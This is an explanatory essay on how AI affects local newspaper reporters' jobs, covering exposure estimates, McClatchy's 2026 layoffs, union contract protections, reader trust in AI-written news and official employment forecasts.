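The newsroom keeps all ten jobs only if it expands its reporting enough to spend as much on reporters as before, even though each story costs less. Many councils meet with no reporter present, so there is plenty left to cover, but somebody has to pay for the coverage. Newspaper reporters earned a median of $46,640 in 2024, according to the *Occupational Outlook Handbook* of the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), so keeping the three reporters costs about $140,000 a year in wages. At $100 a subscription, the extra stories would have to attract or keep 1,400 subscribers. Most people won't pay more for a newspaper because it has seven stories they want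 to read instead of five.

The calculation also treats reporters' hours as interchangeable. If AI saves ten reporters part of each week and the paper lays off three of them, including the one who covers the council, her colleagues will have enough time to take over the beat. But a clerk in the purchasing office who would have shown her an email won't show it to reporters he doesn't know. The paper would publish the same number of stories, but fewer would start with a tip from someone who works for the council.

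Ownership also affects how many jobs are lost. If automation saves three-tenths of each reporter's time, four one-reporter papers with different owners would probably keep all four reporters, because none of them can cut a fraction of a job. One company that owned all four would save the equivalent of 1.2 reporters' time, so it could lay off one reporter and have the other three cover the four towns.

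Tomlinson, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *Working with AI*, a Microsoft study of how people use chatbots, cite bank tellers as a warning against simple predictions about jobs. Cash machines took over one of the tellers' main tasks, but they also made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches and employed more tellers, who spent more of their time on customer relationships. Teller numbers fell later, from around 2010, as customers switched to banking on their phones and stopped visiting branches. A tool that drafts articles resembles the cash machine because it takes over one of a reporter's tasks. It is probably a smaller threat to reporters' jobs than a chatbot that tells people what the council decided, so that they never open the newspaper's website, just as phone banking kept customers out of branches.

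New technology also creates work. In The Conversation in 2019, Nick Diakopoulos described a system that the Associated Press built to label its news photographs. More than a dozen staff spent about 36 person-months on it over a couple of years. About a third of the work needed journalistic judgement, and editors still had to approve the labels afterwards. But that third is only about a year's work for one journalist, at one of the largest news agencies in the world. The Miami Herald's experience is less encouraging. In 2025 it hired an "AI-Assisted Reporter" to oversee articles produced by AI, but by July 2026 that person was simply reporting on real estate, according to an anonymous colleague cited in *Cutting Local Journalists, McClatchy Embraces AI Content* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026).

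### What exposure estimates count

Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could speed up or do. Published figures for reporters range from 15 to 100 per cent, mainly because studies measure different things.

Diakopoulos's 2019 article cited estimates that the AI of the time could automate 15 per cent of a reporter's job and 9 per cent of an editor's. *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) estimated which tasks a language model could help people finish in half the time or less. On the broadest count, which included tasks that would need extra software built around the model, GPT-4 rated 100 per cent of the tasks on the official list for reporters as meeting that threshold. The list includes keeping up relationships with sources, so the rating was generous.

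Tomlinson and colleagues used real conversations instead of predictions. They took a sample of about 100,000 that Americans had with Microsoft's Copilot between January and September 2024, and a language model labelled the work activities in each. An activity counted towards an occupation's score only if it made up at least 0.05 per cent of usage. The researchers then adjusted for how often Copilot completed the task and how often it could handle at least a moderate part of the activity:

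score = sum over activities of (1 if common enough, otherwise 0) × completion rate × share with at least moderate scope × importance to the job

Reporters scored 0.383, the eleventh-highest of any occupation, and editors 0.367. The score doesn't mean that Copilot could do 38 per cent of a reporter's job. Passenger attendants, who look after travellers on trains and buses, scored 0.376, although a chatbot can't help a passenger off a train. The conversations also didn't have to come from reporters. A retired teacher asking Copilot to explain a tax change could count as evidence that AI is useful for gathering and explaining information, which is much of what reporters do.

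Anthropic's measure covers only work use of its model Claude, and gives more weight to conversations in which Claude does the task than to those in which it helps a person do it. AI Work Index, an unofficial website, lists Anthropic's figures by task. One of the reporter's main tasks scores 97 per cent, while arranging interviews and maintaining relationships with sources score zero. Those zeros fit what happened to the AI freelancers who tried to get interviews by email. But researching a story's background also scores zero, which can't be right, since people often use chatbots for that. The software that sorted the conversations probably put the ones about background research under a similar task.

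In August 2026 the US Bureau of Labor Statistics combined five such measures, including Microsoft's and Anthropic's. Its *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* ranks every occupation on each measure, then uses the median ranks to sort occupations into four groups from "low" to "very high". Ranking makes it possible to combine measures that use different units, but it can only show that one occupation is more exposed than another. Three of the five measures are based on AI no better than that of mid-2023.

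| Estimate | Result for reporters | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| The Conversation, 2019 | About 15% | Share of the job that AI could then automate |
| Eloundou and colleagues, 2023 | 100% on the broadest count | Tasks that a language model with extra software could at least halve in time |
| Tomlinson and colleagues | 0.383 | Overlap between the job's activities and successful use of Copilot in 2024 |
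| AI Work Index, from Anthropic's data | 97% on one task, 0% on several | Use of Claude for each task |

BLS also acknowledges that all five measures treat an occupation as a set of independent tasks, but in journalism the tasks depend heavily on one another. Even if AI halved the time the parks reporter spends reading, drafting and checking, she would still have no story until the clerk showed her the email.

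### The cuts of 2026

On 10 September 2026 McClatchy laid off more than 90 unionised journalists and other media workers at 17 newspapers. *McClatchy laid off 40% of its unionized workers* (NewsGuild-CWA, 2026) implies that the company had about 225 union members before the cuts. *For the US news industry, a tough summer draws to a close* (Noveck, 2026), an AP report, puts the share at about 30%, which implies about 300. Neither percentage includes editors or the 13 papers without a union. The Idaho Statesman lost ten of its 18 reporters and three of its four editors, which left a staff of nine.

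The company did not mainly cut the jobs that AI does best. The Charlotte Observer lost its only two investigative reporters, The Kansas City Star lost a government accountability team, and the Miami Herald lost its city hall reporter and everyone who covered neighbouring Broward County. El Nuevo Herald, its Spanish-language sister paper, lost all its writers. The union compiled much of this list and had reason to stress the most painful losses. Even so, a company replacing reporters with software would have started with people who rewrite press releases.

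Greg Farmer, McClatchy's executive vice president for local news, told staff that the chain had deliberately kept up its spending on local reporters for five years and had measured the results. "We cannot continue investing where subscriber interest does not support the investment," he wrote. According to Mills Rodrigo, the company also told the Idaho union that the layoffs were not due to an inability to pay wages. These statements suggest that McClatchy could afford the reporters but expected a better return elsewhere, like the editor in the ten-reporter example who finds that more local reporting doesn't bring in enough subscribers. McClatchy hasn't published its measurements, so outsiders can't judge whether the test was fair.

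AI may have influenced McClatchy's decision to cut staff by making the alternative cheaper. About two years before the cuts, the chain bought Trend Hunter, which uses AI to generate reports on consumer trends. Mills Rodrigo cites a technical analysis that found AI-generated content in up to 20 per cent of the articles on the Miami Herald and Kansas City Star sites. McClatchy's newer tool, which it calls a "content scaling agent", has mostly summarised articles by the chain's own staff, so the cuts will leave it fewer articles to summarise. The headline of Patton (2026), *McClatchy Guts Newsrooms Nationwide Months After Controversial Push to AI*, mentions the cuts and the AI push together, but their order alone doesn't show that one caused the other.

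| Employer | Jobs affected in 2026 | Reason the employer gave | Sign that AI was involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| McClatchy | More than 90 union jobs | Too little interest from subscribers | It expanded AI-written content in the same year |
| Associated Press | 20 US journalists; later 19 video jobs moved to India and 10 photo editors told they would go | Customers' needs; a larger production hub in India | None reported |
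| USA Today Co. | Undisclosed | Audience habits, advertising, technology | Technology was one of several causes named |

Counts of job cuts by cause depend on employers' explanations. Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an American firm that helps laid-off workers find jobs, publishes a monthly tally of announced cuts, sorted by the reason the employer gives. An employer may blame AI to impress investors, or avoid mentioning it because a union contract forbids replacing staff with AI. Someone compiling a tally from Farmer's memo would have no reason to attribute McClatchy's cuts to AI.

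Most of the decline in newspaper jobs came before chatbots. Newspaper publishing lost 77 per cent of its workforce between 2004 and 2024, according to Vault's *Industry Outlook*, which cites the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is about 7 per cent a year, and ChatGPT existed for only the last two of those years. Classified advertising moved to the internet and readers to social media. McClatchy went bankrupt in 2020, and the investment firm Chatham Asset Management bought it for $312 million.

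AI can also cost newspapers money without doing any of their work. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. When Google showed an AI summary above its results, they clicked on an ordinary result in 8 per cent of visits, against 15 per cent when it didn't. Part of the gap may exist because Google shows summaries for questions that are easy to answer in a paragraph. Still, each lost click is a lost chance to show an advertisement or sell a subscription. Nobody has published a breakdown of the 2026 cuts by cause. The most likely explanation is that lost advertising weakened the newspapers, owners decided how much to cut, and AI added pressure by drawing away readers and giving owners cheaper material to publish.

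### What union contracts can prevent

Many NewsGuild contracts require about 30 days' notice before an employer introduces new technology. At The Sacramento Bee, the newsroom learned about the content scaling agent only because an editor asked a reporter to review an AI summary of the reporter's own article. Unions there, at the Idaho Statesman and at McClatchy's four papers in Washington state filed grievances, formal complaints that management has broken a contract. Reporters also refused to let the company put their names on the AI versions. Management in many newsrooms agreed and used editors' names instead, with a note about the use of AI.

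The unions then won stronger terms. According to Columbia Journalism Review's *McClatchy's post-layoff future* (2026), a contract that unions at the Washington and Idaho papers ratified in July bars McClatchy from using AI to replace staff or impersonate journalists, and from disciplining members for a chatbot's mistakes. In August, a few weeks before the layoffs, journalists at the Centre Daily Times in Pennsylvania won the right to withhold their bylines from AI-assisted stories.

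If a grievance isn't settled, it can go to an arbitrator, a neutral person whose ruling both sides have agreed to accept. In late 2025 an arbitrator sided with the union at Politico, an American political news outlet, ruling that the company had broken their contract by introducing two AI products without the required notice or human oversight. One published live summaries of political events during the 2024 campaign, and the other wrote reports for paying subscribers.

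A union that wants to reverse a layoff has a much harder case. Ariane Lange, an investigative reporter at the Bee, told Columbia Journalism Review that her contract says AI can't "directly" lead to layoffs, and that the word leaves the company a lot of room. Bryan Clark, a columnist whom the Idaho Statesman laid off, said the union there would go to arbitration very quickly if McClatchy used AI to make up for the missing staff. He would have a good case if the Statesman began publishing AI-written reports of Boise council meetings. But if the paper stopped covering those meetings, AI would not have replaced anyone, and a clause against replacement would not help. These contracts will probably affect how newspapers use AI more than how many reporters they employ.

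### Do readers mind?

In the Reuters Institute's 2025 survey, far more respondents were comfortable with news made by humans than with news made by AI. This preference may help protect reporters' jobs, though people don't always act on what they tell surveys.

The Decoder's *More people get news from AI chatbots but trust remains low* summarises the Reuters Institute's *Digital News Report 2026*, which found that 10 per cent of people used chatbots for news each week, up from 7 per cent a year earlier. Only 1 per cent called chatbots their main source of news. Among active users, 44 per cent trusted AI-generated news and 4 per cent regularly clicked through to the original reports. Most of the growth came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and parts of Europe, so the change may affect American local newspapers later than the global figure suggests.

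Benjamin Toff and Felix Simon, in *"Or they could just not use it?"* (2023), showed 1,483 Americans AI-written news articles with and without a label identifying them as such. People trusted the outlet less when they saw the label, although they did not find the articles less accurate or fair. Listing an article's sources removed most of this loss of trust. Sacha Altay and Fabrizio Gilardi, in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated* (2024), tested headlines on 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. People rated labelled headlines as less accurate and were less willing to share them, even when the headlines were true or written by a person. The effect was a third as large as that of labelling a headline false. People seemed to assume that "AI-generated" meant no human was involved, so a newsroom that uses the label when AI did only part of the work may lose trust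 because readers think AI did all of it.

A small loss of trust does not necessarily stop people from reading. In *Willingness to Read AI-Generated News Is Not Driven by Their Perceived Quality*, Gilardi and other colleagues (2024) gave 599 people in German-speaking Switzerland articles written by journalists, with AI's help, or by AI alone. Participants rated the quality about the same. After learning how the articles had been made, those who had read the AI versions were more willing to continue reading than those who had read the journalists' articles, but no more willing to read AI-generated news in future. The most likely reason is curiosity, which would wear off.

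Participants in these experiments didn't have to pay for anything. The closest evidence on paying comes from *GenAI Misinformation, Trust, and News Consumption* (Campante, Durante and colleagues, 2025), a field experiment with readers of the German newspaper Süddeutsche Zeitung. Readers who were shown how hard it is to tell real images from AI-generated ones trusted the news less afterwards, including the Süddeutsche, but visited its site slightly more often. Five months later they were 1.1 per cent more likely to still subscribe, which cut the rate of cancellations by about a third. Readers who worry about fakes seem to value a newspaper they believe can spot them. That helps an outlet that still has reporters to do the checking, although the result comes from one national paper with loyal subscribers.

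Readers' discomfort with AI in news seems to be a poor predictor of what they will read for free, but it may better predict what they will pay for. McClatchy could help settle the question by publishing cancellation rates at papers that use its AI tool heavily and at those that don't.

### Official forecasts

The main forecast of reporters' jobs comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which counted 49,300 jobs in 2024, including the self-employed, and projected a 4 per cent fall by 2034. It attributed the fall to declining advertising revenue and mergers between news companies, and did not mention AI. Wagedex, a website that republishes the government's figures, gives a projected fall of 5.9 per cent for 2025 to 2035. BLS expects little or no change in media and communication jobs as a whole.

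For these projections, BLS assumes that productivity and technology will advance at their historical pace, then adjusts for new developments where it sees convincing evidence. BLS's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections* lists arts and media among the groups with the most changes. BLS's *Employment Projections* (2026) says that generative AI may limit demand for some media jobs, and that the method is unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than it has in the past.

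The forecast decline looks small even without faster AI. A 5.9 per cent fall from about 49,300 jobs means losing some 2,900 over ten years, or 290 a year. McClatchy cut nearly a third of that number in a day, though not all of those people were reporters. Newspapers employ 28 per cent of reporters, or about 13,800. If those jobs disappeared as fast as newspaper jobs overall did from 2004 to 2024, about 7,200 would go in a decade, or 15 per cent of all reporters' jobs. Printers and advertising staff may have lost their jobs faster than reporters did, but even at half the yearly rate, the loss would be about 8.5 per cent of all reporters' jobs. The official forecast can be right only if newspapers' decline slows sharply or other employers hire many of the reporters newspapers lay off.

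Some journalists who lose newsroom jobs will work for themselves. BuzzStream's *How Many Journalists Are There in the US?* (2026) explains that the government's payroll survey omits freelancers, while the census includes them. A reporter who loses a job and starts a newsletter therefore drops out of the payroll survey but still appears in the census, probably with a smaller income.

Forecasts have often underestimated what AI would be able to do. In 2019 Diakopoulos wrote that AI could do none of the listening, responding, pushing back and negotiating with sources that reporting requires. Six years later a voice agent was interviewing thousands of job applicants in the Philippines, and by 2026 the best models were matching or beating professionals in most of OpenAI's GDPval comparisons. Tomlinson and colleagues found that earlier expert ratings had underestimated how useful AI would be to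 proofreaders and software developers. A forecast that reporters' jobs are safe because AI can't currently do some part of them is likely to prove wrong.

The opposing argument is that institutions set the pace of automation. BLS notes that technology has usually changed occupations gradually, because employers and workers need time to fit it into their business. McClatchy's history supports this. Its Miami Herald announced a real estate "bot" in 2021, and five years later the chain's main AI tool was still summarising articles that people had reported. The argument is strongest for work that depends on outsiders, such as gaining a frightened clerk's trust, which a better model doesn't speed up.

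The slow pace of automation is a weak reason to expect stable newsroom employment. Building software that can cover a city hall takes years, but an owner can cut the city hall beat at once. Institutions can slow the use of AI without slowing layoffs, and a company that expects AI to improve has a reason to leave vacancies unfilled before the software is ready. Reporters' jobs will therefore probably fall by more than the officially projected 5.9 per cent, perhaps by several times as much, and in many places their work will go undone.

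### Training and paying for investigations

Reporters often begin at small outlets and move to larger ones, and they learn much of the job on routine stories. In the parks case, the reporter got the email because she had spent three years covering dull council business accurately. If AI takes over routine reporting, future reporters could lack the skills and contacts that investigations require.

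The risk to trainees depends on which routine work is automated. A trainee who rewrites fourteen press releases a day learns little except how to type quickly, so little is lost if software does that job. A trainee who sits through council meetings learns which officials avoid questions and which will talk in the corridor afterwards. This training is a by-product of the reporting and doesn't appear in the newspaper's accounts. Software can now summarise a recording of the meeting, so an editor who only wants the summary has no reason to send anyone.

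Evidence from other occupations is mixed. Tomlinson and colleagues cite some studies that found AI had little or no effect on earnings, hours or unemployment, and others that found employers hiring fewer young workers in particular roles. For reporters, the latest official projections imply fewer chances to enter the trade, with 3,400 openings a year, down 17 per cent from 4,100 in the previous projections. Beginners will also have to compete for these openings with experienced people whom McClatchy and others have laid off.

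Routine news only partly pays for investigations. For much of the last century, advertising paid for both, and a newspaper with a local monopoly on classified ads could afford reporters whose stories attracted few buyers. Newspapers lost most of that money before AI could write an article. AI could help at first by cutting the cost of routine stories, leaving more money for other reporting. In the ten-reporter newsroom, the 120 hours saved each week would be enough for three full-time investigative reporters.

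That advantage won't last if every competitor has the same software. Once any website can publish a decent summary of a council meeting, and a chatbot can give it away, readers will have little reason to pay for one. A local paper would then have to attract subscribers with reporting that nobody else has. Farmer made a similar case to McClatchy's staff, promising to invest in journalism that is "differentiated, consequential and difficult to replicate", while the company cut both of Charlotte's investigative reporters. Investigations are hard to copy, but most of their benefit goes to people who don't subscribe, so a company that measures subscriber interest will tend to undervalue them.

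Donors, public funding and the largest national papers can fill some of the gap. The New York Times has enough subscribers to pay for both AI tools and investigative reporters, and it could train beginners itself. That would keep investigative skills alive at national outlets but do little for Tacoma, where a national reporter would arrive only after a scandal had become big enough to draw national attention.
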